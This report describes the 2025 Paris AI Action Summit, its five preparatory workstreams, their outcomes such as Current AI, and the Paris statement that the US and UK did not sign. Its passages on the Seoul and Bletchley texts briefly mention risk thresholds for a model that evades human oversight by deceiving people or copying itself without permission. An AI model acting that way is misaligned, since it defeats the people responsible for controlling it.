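# The Five Workstreams of the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

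## Why France widened the agenda, and how the five workstreams were set up

The AI Action Summit was an international meeting on artificial intelligence that France and India co-chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in a series, after summits hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and by South Korea and the UK in Seoul in May 2024. The Paris summit was much larger than the first two, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli's overview for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

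The summit produced Current AI, a public-private partnership to fund AI in the public interest, which started with €400 million according to the French Foreign Ministry's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2025). About 60 countries and regional bodies endorsed the summit's non-binding closing text, the Paris statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign it. Many people who had welcomed Bletchley objected to the direction of the Paris meeting because it moved away from preventing severe harm by the most capable models. CSIS reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

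France divided preparation for the summit into five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global AI governance. How much this changed the agenda depends on what the first two summits were for and what work they left for France.

### What Bletchley and Seoul left for Paris

The British government called the Bletchley summit to agree on next steps for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They considered misuse, loss of human control and sudden leaps in capability the most pressing dangers. On the first day, the UK Government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European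 Union had agreed to a joint declaration.

On the second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing. It consisted of leaders from ten countries and the EU, but not China, and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and France's Mistral AI (UK Government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). They backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The UK also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead an expert review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report.

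Participants at Bletchley put off the harder questions, and the UK Government listed eight more ambitious ideas for the Korean and French summits to revisit. Several would have bound companies tightly, such as giving voluntary commitments legal force, presuming a model dangerous until its developer had proved it safe, and having governments test models early in their training. But the list also included open-source models, election interference and the need to spread AI's benefits widely. Many participants already wanted a broader agenda at Bletchley, fifteen months before Paris, with governments tackling present harms as urgently as frontier risks.

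The Seoul summit moved some way towards a wider agenda. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as interrelated goals, in a text reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The Korean hosts had also dropped "safety" from the summit's name. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary promises about managing the risks of their models. China attended but did not sign the governments' texts, though it later signed in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes in its history of British AI policy.

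Three pieces of work from the Seoul summit were due by the Paris summit. Bengio's group was to finish its scientific report. Companies that had not yet published a safety framework were to do so, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop proposals on risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without mitigation. Their examples were a model that gives real help to a non-state group seeking chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight.

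*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative prepared before the Paris meeting, names this habit of assigning work between summits as one of the series' two strengths. The other was its focus on the most capable systems, which no other international forum dealt with specifically.

### The hosts' case for "action"

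In March 2024 President Emmanuel Macron put Anne Bouverot in charge of the Paris summit, according to a handbook by AFNU (2025), the French United Nations association. Bouverot, an engineer with a doctorate in AI, had just finished co-chairing a national AI commission. The commission's report already contained much of what France would bring to the summit. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), the report recommended a €500 million international fund for public interest AI, a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization that would set binding standards.

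Bouverot explained the change of name in July 2024, in an interview with the Washington AI Network (2024) podcast. She said "safety" "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". "Action" was meant to show the public, after two summits, that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She praised the voluntary commitments of the earlier summits but thought there was little more to gain from adding to them. She also wanted to include people beyond the "happy few". People in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia were asking her for computing power, data and practical training. She asked what a summit discussion of frontier models would "mean for citizens around the world", and preferred to talk about detecting cancer, changing education and dealing with climate change.

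Bouverot had a better argument on safety than the slogan suggests. When her interviewer objected that "voluntary" means nobody checks, she agreed, and proposed setting standards and publishing how each company measures up to them. That would be firmer than another round of pledges. But a standard for severe risk would need something like the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, which she did not mention.

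To make the case for inclusion, the organisers wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* that seven countries take part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 take part in none. The figure probably comes from a United Nations report that examined seven prominent initiatives outside the UN system and found seven countries in all of them and 118 in none, mostly in the global South. Because that sample leaves out the UN's own work, the number overstates how far the 119 countries are outside AI governance. The seven are the members of the G7, including France. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* found nothing ominous in this, since AI has advanced furthest in those countries and one would expect them to move first. That explains how the gap arose, but it doesn't give the absent countries a say in systems that their citizens will use. Respondents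 to the summit's consultations had told Bouverot that they did not want to be passive consumers of AI.

In his editorial for the press kit, Macron called the future of AI a political issue, "one of sovereignty and strategic independence", and listed independent access to AI resources among the summit's priorities. The organisers added an economic argument elsewhere in the kit, saying that a few private companies dominate the market excessively and that countries without leverage over a critical technology lose part of their sovereignty. Hadrien Pouget of the Carnegie Endowment placed this in a Gaullist tradition of seeking a European "third way" between the great powers. *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024) shows that the argument bears directly on frontier safety, the work of preventing severe harm from frontier AI. Bouverot's commission had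 largely dismissed the extreme risks as hype, and it suspected that they served to justify barriers to entry that would protect dominant firms, mostly American ones. As an example, it cited a US order requiring American providers of computing power to report when foreigners train powerful models, which it saw as a way to slow down foreign competitors and spy on them.

If that suspicion is right, a safety regime designed by the leading countries can itself do harm, and including more participants is a kind of protection. This is the strongest form of the hosts' case, but it does not show that the risks are unreal. Pouget warned in 2024 that if France simply denied them, both public and expert opinion would be against it.

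The organisers summed up their programme as "science, solutions and standards", all of which every country should be able to use. Bletchley had started work on a scientific consensus. Paris was to add open technical tools, and then common standards to keep national rules from diverging. On this account, Paris was a later stage of the same series of summits.

French officials were also open about their national interest. Five days before the summit, Bouverot told a parliamentary committee that France had a clear economic objective, to put itself and Europe on the world map of AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 31*, 2025). She also described a third way, distinct from the American and the Chinese, built on smaller open-source models. At the end of the first day, Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in France and thanked his audience for choosing France and Europe (*Déclaration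 de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025).

That mixture made some observers wary. Neuillé (2025) recalled in *From Safety To Action* that France had joined Germany and Italy in trying to loosen the EU's AI Act during its negotiation, partly for the sake of companies like Mistral. Pouget thought France would have to convince others that it was not simply protecting its own would-be champions. The two motives are hard to separate, because open models help countries without a large AI industry and are also what Mistral is known for.

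Velasco and colleagues raised a more practical worry. Covering more subjects attracts more countries, but it also brings in many more technology companies and can entangle a summit in old disputes, such as those over regulating social media. They were not convinced that work or culture needed coordination at this level. They proposed a summit with a core on advanced AI for the leading countries and developers, and a second, more open part in which the host could pursue the public interest. The memo assumes that advanced AI must stay central, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement with people who reject that premise. But it shows that a host could broaden the summit while keeping a protected place for frontier safety.

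### How France organised the preparation

Bouverot, Macron's special envoy, led the preparations. Five thematic envoys worked under her, one for each workstream. Each ran a contact group of governments, companies, researchers and civil society bodies, which met from the summer of 2024 to prepare that workstream's results. A secretariat handled the logistics, and the foreign ministry coordinated the contributions of the other French ministries.

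A steering committee gave the five groups their general direction. According to the AI Action Summit press kit, it met five times and included representatives of some 40 countries and international institutions, together with people from universities, business and civil society. The French Foreign Ministry's web page *AI Action Summit* (2025) gives the number of countries and institutions as some 30. The press kit lists more than 700 participants in the contact groups, while the ministry's page lists more than 800. In her introduction to the kit, Bouverot wrote of 700 people in the groups and, separately, of 800 companies and civil society organisations that her team had consulted, so someone may have mixed up the two figures.

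Outsiders could contribute in several ways. Five organisations, including the French National Digital Council and the consultation platform Make.org, ran an online public consultation in which 11,000 citizens took part, according to the French Foreign Ministry. More than 500 organisations attended five meetings for civil society. About 100 preparatory events took place around the world under the label "Road to the Summit", and the Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit, selected about 50 public interest projects from an open call. The process was much more open than Bletchley's. It is harder to tell how much weight the envoys gave to what they heard, because the organisers published the number of contributions in the kit but no account of how they were used.

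Besides co-chairing the February summit, India was a member of the steering committee and all five contact groups, and it co-chaired the group on global governance. Neuillé read this arrangement as a way to raise the standing of emerging countries in the summit series. It also suited France's claim to speak for more than the G7.

### The five workstreams

The aims in the table follow *France Hosts Third International AI Summit* (2025), a summary the law firm Akin published after the summit. The envoys and group sizes come from the press kit.

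| Workstream | Thematic envoy | Stated aim | Contact group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Martin Tisné | Build open public infrastructure for AI that brings social, economic and environmental benefits | More than 200 people |
| Future of work | Sana de Courcelles | Promote uses of AI that raise productivity and well-being | Almost 40 representatives |
| Innovation and culture | Roxanne Varza | Support sustainable innovation, notably with the cultural industries | No clear figure |
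| Trust in AI | Guillaume Poupard | Consolidate ways of building trust, based on scientific consensus about safety and security | More than 20 states, some 50 civil society organisations, around 30 companies |
| Global AI governance | Henri Verdier | Shape an effective and inclusive international framework | 70 partners |

**Public interest AI** was the hosts' priority, and Bouverot called it the main result she hoped for. Tisné's group started from three problems. Inequality was growing between those who control AI and those who only use it. Progress was concentrated in a few private companies. Social problems such as cancer were going unsolved because data were scarce and the projects addressing these problems were scattered. The planned remedy was a global incubator that would support shared datasets, open models and ways for citizens to take part. The group had met three times between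 June 2024 and the summit.

Velasco and colleagues define public interest AI as AI whose primary goal is the collective well-being and long-term interests of society. The summit's hosts used the term more narrowly, for data, models and tools built to be shared and to serve social needs that the market neglects. In the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the initiative covers digital public goods and help with data, computing power, auditing and talent, among other things. A company's closed system for reading cancer scans could meet the first definition but would fit the second badly, because a health ministry elsewhere could not adapt it or run it independently.

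De Courcelles's group covered the **future of work** at a time when AI was already changing the labour market. In her July interview, Bouverot guessed that some jobs would vanish, some would appear and about 80 percent would change, so employers would have to retrain people and reorganise their work. She did not expect countries with such different labour laws to agree on common rules. The group would instead share good practice, and she pointed to Germany, where employers and unions have long discussed technological change at a high level. "You cannot do this transformation against the unions", she said. The group also planned a network of observatories to measure AI's effects on jobs, including those of algorithms that manage workers. The group was small, with almost 40 representatives, but it included governments, employers, unions and academics.

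**Innovation and culture**, under Varza, had the loosest boundaries. The problem it addressed was that AI was spreading quickly through every sector without an agreed framework, and that the cultural sector was especially exposed because of copyright. The organisers wanted faster adoption and fewer barriers for small innovators, but also respect for intellectual property, payment for creators, support for reliable journalism and AI in more languages. These aims can conflict, since developers who need a lot of text and music would rather not pay for all of it. The press kit also put the environment under this heading. The only figure it gave there, more than 150 organisations in 20 countries, seems to describe the work on sustainable AI and not Varza's group as a whole.

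Verdier's group worked on **global AI governance**. The G7, the EU, the Bletchley process and groups of companies had all launched schemes, some of which competed, and small firms struggled to work across different legal systems. Julien Nocetti, a foreign ministry adviser speaking in a personal capacity, told the Assemblée nationale committee that there were more than 300 governance initiatives. The group's 70 partners set out to survey the needs, actors and principles involved. France had scaled back its ambitions since March 2024, when Bouverot's commission wanted a World AI Organization with binding standards. By February 2025 the organisers were writing that a single governance initiative "is not the answer" and that existing ones should coordinate.

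**Trust in AI**, under Poupard, took over the work of the Bletchley and Seoul summits. The organisers called safety and security "central to trust", and trust a precondition for public interest AI. But the group had to cover frontier safety alongside cybersecurity, the manipulation of information, ethics and discrimination. Two items in the AI Action Summit press kit clearly concern frontier safety: identifying and controlling serious risks from malicious use, and taking stock of the voluntary commitments that the leading companies had already made. The description of the workstream does not cover loss of human control, one of the main concerns at Bletchley, or the thresholds for severe risk that ministers had promised to develop before Paris. The press kit is only a summary, and the group may have discussed both, but their absence from the public account is striking given that France had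 signed the Seoul text.

Bengio's review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), ran alongside the workstreams. More than 90 experts contributed to it, and it came out shortly before the summit. In the foreword, its British and French sponsors presented it as a foundation for the discussions in Paris and wrote that there would be "no adoption of this technology without safety". Delegates therefore had an up-to-date survey of frontier risks, including those that the workstream's public description left out.

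Bouverot had set the main limit on Poupard's group by July 2024, when the contact groups were only beginning their work. That month, she told the Washington AI Network that she wanted to continue the earlier summits' work on testing through the network of safety institutes, but that there should be no further voluntary commitments. The group could still review what companies had promised in Seoul.

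## What the five workstreams produced

The French government counted about 60 results from the summit and grouped them as the "Paris actions for AI". In a May 2025 memo, the French Foreign Ministry sorted the main ones under three aims: giving everyone the means to benefit from AI, making AI sustainable, and strengthening its international governance. Two of the workstreams, trust and the future of work, have no heading in the memo.

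Current AI grew out of a contact group, but the far larger investment pledges came from companies and funds that used the summit to announce them. Several other announcements that week also had little to do with the workstream they fall under.

### Public interest AI

Current AI is the incubator that Tisné's group had planned. Governments referred to it in the Paris statement as a public interest AI platform and incubator, according to techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*

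Current AI pools money from governments, foundations and companies, and awards it as grants. The MacArthur Foundation's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) lists its core partners at launch as the French government, Google, Salesforce, the AI Collaborative and three American foundations (Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern). Other companies joined as "supporters", including Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, took that label to mean they had committed less money.

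Tisné, the envoy who ran the workstream, was also chief executive of one of its main funders, the AI Collaborative, which belongs to the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. His dual role probably helped the group to arrive in Paris with funding. It also meant that one person had a leading part in defining the problem, running the consultation and founding the organisation that would receive the money.

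The partners planned to spend the money on data, openness and accountability. Tisné told Kahn that the bottleneck for public interest AI was data, not computing power. Much of the data needed to build a model that helps cure cancer is not on the internet. Governments often hold such data but make it hard to use, and they could also collect data that no company could, provided they protect people's privacy. But poorer regions had asked Bouverot for computing power, and Macron also promised access to it in his launch statement.

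Under openness, Tisné wanted to fund open-source tools and small models for particular uses. Small models need less energy and are easier for their developers to check for bias. He thought the market "could go either way", towards a few firms with proprietary models or towards open models. Accountability covers audits of models and datasets, ways to measure AI's social and environmental effects, and public involvement in decisions about AI.

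The partners announced initial commitments of $400 million. They aimed to raise a total of $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New partnership to promote public interest AI*. The French Foreign Ministry gave the initial sum as €400 million. The launch release and the funders use dollars, so the ministry seems to have changed the currency without converting the figure.

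France's share was €100 million, although some accounts give it in dollars. The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* gives the figure in euros, and Granted AI, a grants directory, reproduces an endorsement of the partnership that includes the line "France will contribute 100 million euros". That was about $103 million at the February 2025 exchange rate, or about a quarter of the $400 million total. Current AI began with a little over three quarters of the €500 million that Bouverot's national commission had recommended. Foundations and companies were among the main contributors.

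Most of the other governments offered political support. The launch release listed eight of them alongside France, including Germany, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, but France was the only government among the core partners. Euronews (2025) counted eleven governments in all. By May the French Foreign Ministry counted ten signatories of a charter supporting the partnership, including India, which was not on the launch list.

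#### Current AI's record to 2026

Current AI's chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, previously led AI strategy at Mozilla, according to the *Biography* on her website. The partnership has focused first on languages. Half of the languages spoken today are at risk of dying out, and English dominates the big AI models. Bdeir told reporters that technology companies build multilingual models to expand their markets, "regardless of consent or context". For some Indigenous languages, she said, developers have used missionaries' Bible translations as training data before the communities had agreed to anything.

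In India, Current AI worked with the government's language unit on Suno Sutra, a pocket-sized device that runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. The Next Web reported that the partners had released it as open source so that others could build on it. Because it works offline, it suits villages with poor coverage and lets people keep their data local. Its reach will depend on whether governments or manufacturers produce it in quantity.

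In July 2026 Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an open-source chatbot, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as safety tools or computing power. It runs on Apertus, a model that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released along with its training data and methods. Alpha Chat does not present itself as a person or encourage people to stay online as long as possible. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and which tools the chatbot is using, and they can delete all their data with one click.

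Alpha Chat is the clearest example so far of what the hosts meant by public interest AI, because a health ministry could take the components and adapt them for its own use. But it is an early prototype. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes it as experimental and the first milestone in a 12-month sprint towards a full product. AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours* announced a version 0.2. The most demanding component, the model, came from Switzerland's national programme. Current AI picked it after an independent evaluation of the available open models' provenance, openness, governance and language coverage. General capability was not among the listed criteria, but it will matter to users who can already get free models from large companies.

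The partnership has also agreed with Sakana AI to build shared open tools for Japanese and for communities in the global South that the big models serve poorly.

Current AI awarded its first grants in June 2026, sixteen months after the launch. The Next Web reported that the grants totalled $3.2 million and went to four organisations working in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, offline tools that keep Indigenous data within the Amazon territory it comes from, and tools for auditing AI systems. They fit the three areas announced in Paris, but none of the projects described concerns health, which the founders had listed among their highest priorities.

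The grants amount to 0.8 percent of the initial $400 million. That figure understates what Current AI has done with its money, because it leaves out staff costs and projects such as Suno Sutra and Alpha Chat, but the start has still been slow. When asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied that "scale is not always the measure" and called that way of thinking "the Big Tech paradigm". She has a point about language projects, where a small, careful dataset made with the language's speakers can be worth more than a large one taken without their consent. But the founders chose scale as a measure themselves when they promised "large-scale initiatives" in the launch release.

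Current AI is also behind on fundraising. By July 2026, more than a quarter of the way through its five years, it had secured over $400 million in commitments, about 16 percent of its $2.5 billion target. That is roughly the same amount it had at launch.

### Future of work

In the Paris statement, governments adopted the network of observatories that de Courcelles's group had planned. The observatories were to help governments anticipate how AI would affect workplaces, training and education. CSIS listed the network among the few concrete actions the signatories agreed to.

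There is a good case for better measurement. In its May 2025 memo, the French Foreign Ministry still relied on a July 2023 estimate from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that 27 percent of jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. That estimate predates today's AI agents. It also describes whole occupations and does not show whether employers are cutting jobs, changing them or hiring fewer young people. National observatories that used the same definitions could measure these changes and compare the results across countries.

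The signatories set no budget or deadline for the network in the Paris statement. In France, the labour ministry took charge of following up the workstream's results, and by May 2025 it was running webinars on AI's effects at work. Webinars can spread good practice, the group's other aim, but they do not produce the comparable data the observatories were supposed to collect.

Companies also signed a voluntary pledge on trustworthy AI at work, with promises on training, privacy and dialogue with employees. Christy Hoffman, the general secretary of UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, warned at the time of the summit that AI could increase inequality. The workstream's results do little to address that concern. An observatory can show whether the gains from AI are going to owners rather than workers, but others would have to change how those gains are shared,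 through wages, taxes or collective bargaining. Bouverot had ruled out common rules from the start, and the voluntary pledge gives unions no new power to enforce its terms.

### Innovation and culture

The largest results under this heading came from outside Varza's group. France's ecology ministry started and ran the Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology. Its members want to reduce AI's energy use and environmental footprint, and to use AI for environmental purposes. By May 2025 the coalition had nearly 140 partners, including 37 large companies and 14 countries.

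Members of the coalition commit to little. CSIS noted that the signatories of the Paris statement agreed to step up their work on AI's environmental impact "without substantial commitments". A member company can increase its total electricity use every year, as long as it also supports research on efficiency.

In the Paris statement, as quoted by the research site AI for Less Suffering, governments welcomed "an observatory on the energy impact of AI with the International Energy Agency". The agency opened its observatory in April 2025, alongside a large report on energy and AI. Policymakers needed better figures. For example, the French Foreign Ministry's memo equates the energy use of one ChatGPT query with that of ten Google searches, but doesn't specify the model or the length of the answer, both of which greatly affect the energy used.

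The summit settled none of the copyright questions on which the workstream's aims conflicted: whether developers need permission to train on books and music, whether they must disclose what they used, and how they should pay for it. The organisers' press kit (available on Relayto) had called intellectual property "particularly sensitive" and promised that "no subject will be avoided". In the Paris statement, however, governments only included the protection of intellectual property rights in a list of questions for global reflection.

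About 4,200 people attended the summit's Business Day at Station F, the Paris start-up campus that Varza directs, including participants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, the headline figure of the week. Almost half was a €50 billion pledge from MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates, for a campus and a data centre of up to one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Amazon pledged €6 billion for data centres and cloud computing. The French Foreign Ministry attributed MGX's interest to France's supply of low-carbon electricity.

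The ministry's list also included two European sums that cannot be part of the French total. One was €200 billion for InvestAI, a figure that combines a European Commission programme with private financing from companies in a European "AI champions" initiative. The other was €20 billion from the Commission for AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training advanced models.

These announcements were timed for the summit and did not need any contact group's agreement. Investors spend such sums over many years and can change their plans. But the announcements show where the money went, with pledges for France alone about 280 times the initial commitments to Current AI. Investors expect a return on a data centre, whereas Bdeir describes Current AI's backers as "funders" who don't expect one. An open dataset for a language with few speakers will rarely make a profit, which is why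 the hosts thought it needed public money.

### Trust in AI

The best-funded new project in this area is Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that works on child safety online. Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched it at the summit with more than $27 million in funding, according to Jackson in *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a founding partner. ROOST develops free, open-source tools that help companies and public bodies detect, review and report child sexual abuse material. Small platforms that cannot afford their own moderation software could use them. In October 2025, OpenAI released two open models for classifying harmful content after testing them with ROOST.

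The companies and foundations behind ROOST had organised it themselves, and it would fit just as well under public interest AI. Euronews reported that six data authorities signed a joint declaration at the end of the summit, agreeing to share information and work together. Neither ROOST nor the declaration concerns frontier safety.

Poupard had previously directed ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency, and the workstream's practical side reflected that background. During the summit, the agency ran a crisis exercise where participants rehearsed responding to a cyberattack involving AI systems. Such exercises expose gaps in how organisations communicate and assign responsibility for decisions. They can improve the defence of systems already in use, but they do not test whether a new model is dangerous.

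The French government announced INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI and its security, on 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit. The institute brings together four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a team of government specialists in digital platforms. The prime minister's office for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry. Its work includes analysing risks to national security and evaluating the performance and reliability of models.

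The French government set up INESIA without needing the agreement of Poupard's contact group, but INESIA is still the result closest to the work begun at Bletchley. It gave France a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. It was a lighter organization than the British institute, which had its own staff and budget. The French government created no new legal entity and relied on people in the four member bodies.

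### Global AI governance

Verdier's group mapped the needs and actors involved in governing AI, as it had set out to do. The French Foreign Ministry lists the map among the summit's achievements. Because there are so many governance initiatives, a map could help a small country decide which meetings to attend, though it would not give that country a vote in them.

France also used the summit to promote the Global Partnership on AI, a body linked to the OECD that brings governments together with outside experts. Ministers from its 44 members met informally in Paris and discussed admitting more countries. Cambodia, Croatia, Kazakhstan, Malta, Morocco, Romania and Rwanda announced their interest in joining. This was a small but direct response to the organisers' complaint about countries left out of the main initiatives.

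The most consequential text from the group, which included 29 states, was a statement by its co-chairs. It supported two bodies that the United Nations was planning, an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. UN members had agreed to create both when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, but governments were still negotiating the details at the time of the statement.

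The UN General Assembly established the two bodies in August 2025. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The United States voted against the appointments. The members are to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in a yearly report, but they may not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The Dialogue is a meeting, open to every UN member, where governments and other interested parties discuss the panel's findings and exchange experience. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can set binding standards, a power Bouverot's commission had wanted for its World AI Organization.

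## The Paris statement, and why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

Governments endorsed the six-paragraph Paris statement as the summit closed on 11 February 2025. EU member states voted on it as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, excluding military systems.

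After two paragraphs of principles, the Paris statement lists six priorities and three actions. It does not label them by workstream, but most are easy to trace to one.

| Priority | Workstream it came from | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides | Public interest AI | A platform and incubator, which became Current AI |
| AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy | Trust in AI | None |
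| Good conditions for innovation, without market concentration | Innovation and culture, with some of public interest AI | None |
| Benefits for workers and labour markets | Future of work | A network of observatories |
| AI that is sustainable for people and the planet | Innovation and culture | An observatory on AI's energy use |
| Better coordination of international governance | Global AI governance | None |

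The innovation and culture group built on work by the International Energy Agency and other bodies, according to AFNU's handbook. Apart from intellectual property, the only cultural topic left in the Paris statement is linguistic diversity, which appears in a list of questions for "global reflection" alongside safety, human rights and consumer protection.

That list is in the paragraph on governance, where the signatories also reaffirmed their support for the scientific panel and the dialogue planned at the UN. The paragraph on trust and safety has only three sentences. In it, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see.

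Poupard's group worked on the international network of AI safety institutes, the International AI Safety Report and the Seoul commitments, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, whose officials took part. Of these, the statement mentions only the Seoul commitments.

### A text settled before the leaders met

The European Commission negotiated for the EU and showed drafts to national delegates on 14, 21 and 31 January, according to the Council of the European Union (2025). The Commission submitted a final version on 4 February, and all the delegations had voted for it by the evening of 6 February. Nearly half of the eventual signatories had therefore approved the text four days before the summit opened.

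The Council of the European Union's copy of 7 February, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has only one substantive sentence that differs from the published text. In the copy, the signatories had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance", but in the published text they only "take notes of efforts and discussions" in international forums, and so no longer present the map as a joint achievement. The map was the work of the governance group, whose co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, call it a "cartography" in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

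This was probably not a last-minute concession, because a draft dated 30 January, which appeared in Transformer's *Leaked*, already had the published wording. Either the drafters changed the sentence and then changed it back, or the Council circulated a version from another stage of the talks. The paragraph on trust and safety is the same in all three versions.

### Who signed

The official list has 60 signatories: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada has the same names as the French version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), issued by the French president's office.

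Counts of the signatories vary. *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says* (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025) gave the correct figures on the day. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* gives 60 countries, apparently because it counts the two regional bodies as countries. CSIS counted 61 countries and blocs, while Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gives 61 countries plus the two bodies.

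Much of the confusion probably comes from an earlier list of 73 entries in the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It included Estonia twice, left out Cambodia, and mixed governments with 13 other organisations, among them UNESCO, Sciences Po and Hugging Face. Reporters counting only the governments could reach different totals. According to *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill, the Élysée had also told Reuters that more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

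China and India both signed, as did all 27 EU members and every G7 country except the United States and the United Kingdom. The statement had 58 country signatories, about twice the 28 that joined the Bletchley declaration. But EU members make up nearly half of the 58, and only seven are African, so the list is less global than its length suggests. Six countries that joined the Bletchley declaration did not sign in Paris: the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The absence of the other four drew far less attention than that of the United States and the United Kingdom.

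### Severe risks in the three summit texts

The British government complained that the statement avoided hard questions about security. The best way to test that complaint is to compare the statement with the texts of the earlier summits.

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that act against what people want from them. They agreed to develop policies to address these risks, including tools for safety testing.

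The leaders who met in Seoul used milder language. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) mentions a "broad range of risks" but has no passage on severe or catastrophic harm. The leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop frontier AI and backed the new safety institutes. Their ministers were much more specific a day later, promising to work on thresholds for "severe risks" such as help with chemical or biological weapons. In their statement, which the Australian Government reproduces, they added that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

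The only risks that governments named in the Paris statement were those to information integrity. The statement does not mention frontier AI, weapons, loss of human control, safety testing or thresholds. Its only link to severe harm is indirect, through a mention of the "voluntary commitments launched" at the earlier Bletchley Park and Seoul summits.

The Paris statement retreated from what governments had agreed in Seoul. There, they had noted the companies' commitments and taken on work of their own. In Paris they noted the same commitments again, but neither reported on their own work nor set a new date for it. A commentary on eTrade for all describes "noted" as diplomatic language that falls just short of ignoring something. That reading is too harsh, because the leaders in Seoul had used the same verb, and the American and British governments had both signed.

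### The American refusal

The United States gave no official reason for not signing, as Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* noted. The best public evidence of its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech on the second day, together with press reports of what the administration disliked.

Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In the transcript, Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), his examples are European. He attacked the EU's Digital Services Act for making American companies police what governments consider misinformation. He also said that the EU's data protection law burdened small firms so heavily that some blocked European users.

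He was suspicious of safety rules in particular. He said that when a dominant company calls for them, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Bouverot's national commission had voiced almost the same suspicion about American firms a year earlier.

In the second half of the speech, Vance accused authoritarian governments of stealing AI and using it for surveillance and propaganda. He warned that partnering with them means "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". His examples were subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and CSIS took the passage as a hint at China. The warning was more pointed because the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a capable reasoning model for free a few weeks earlier, and shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia had fallen by 17 percent, as DW recalled.

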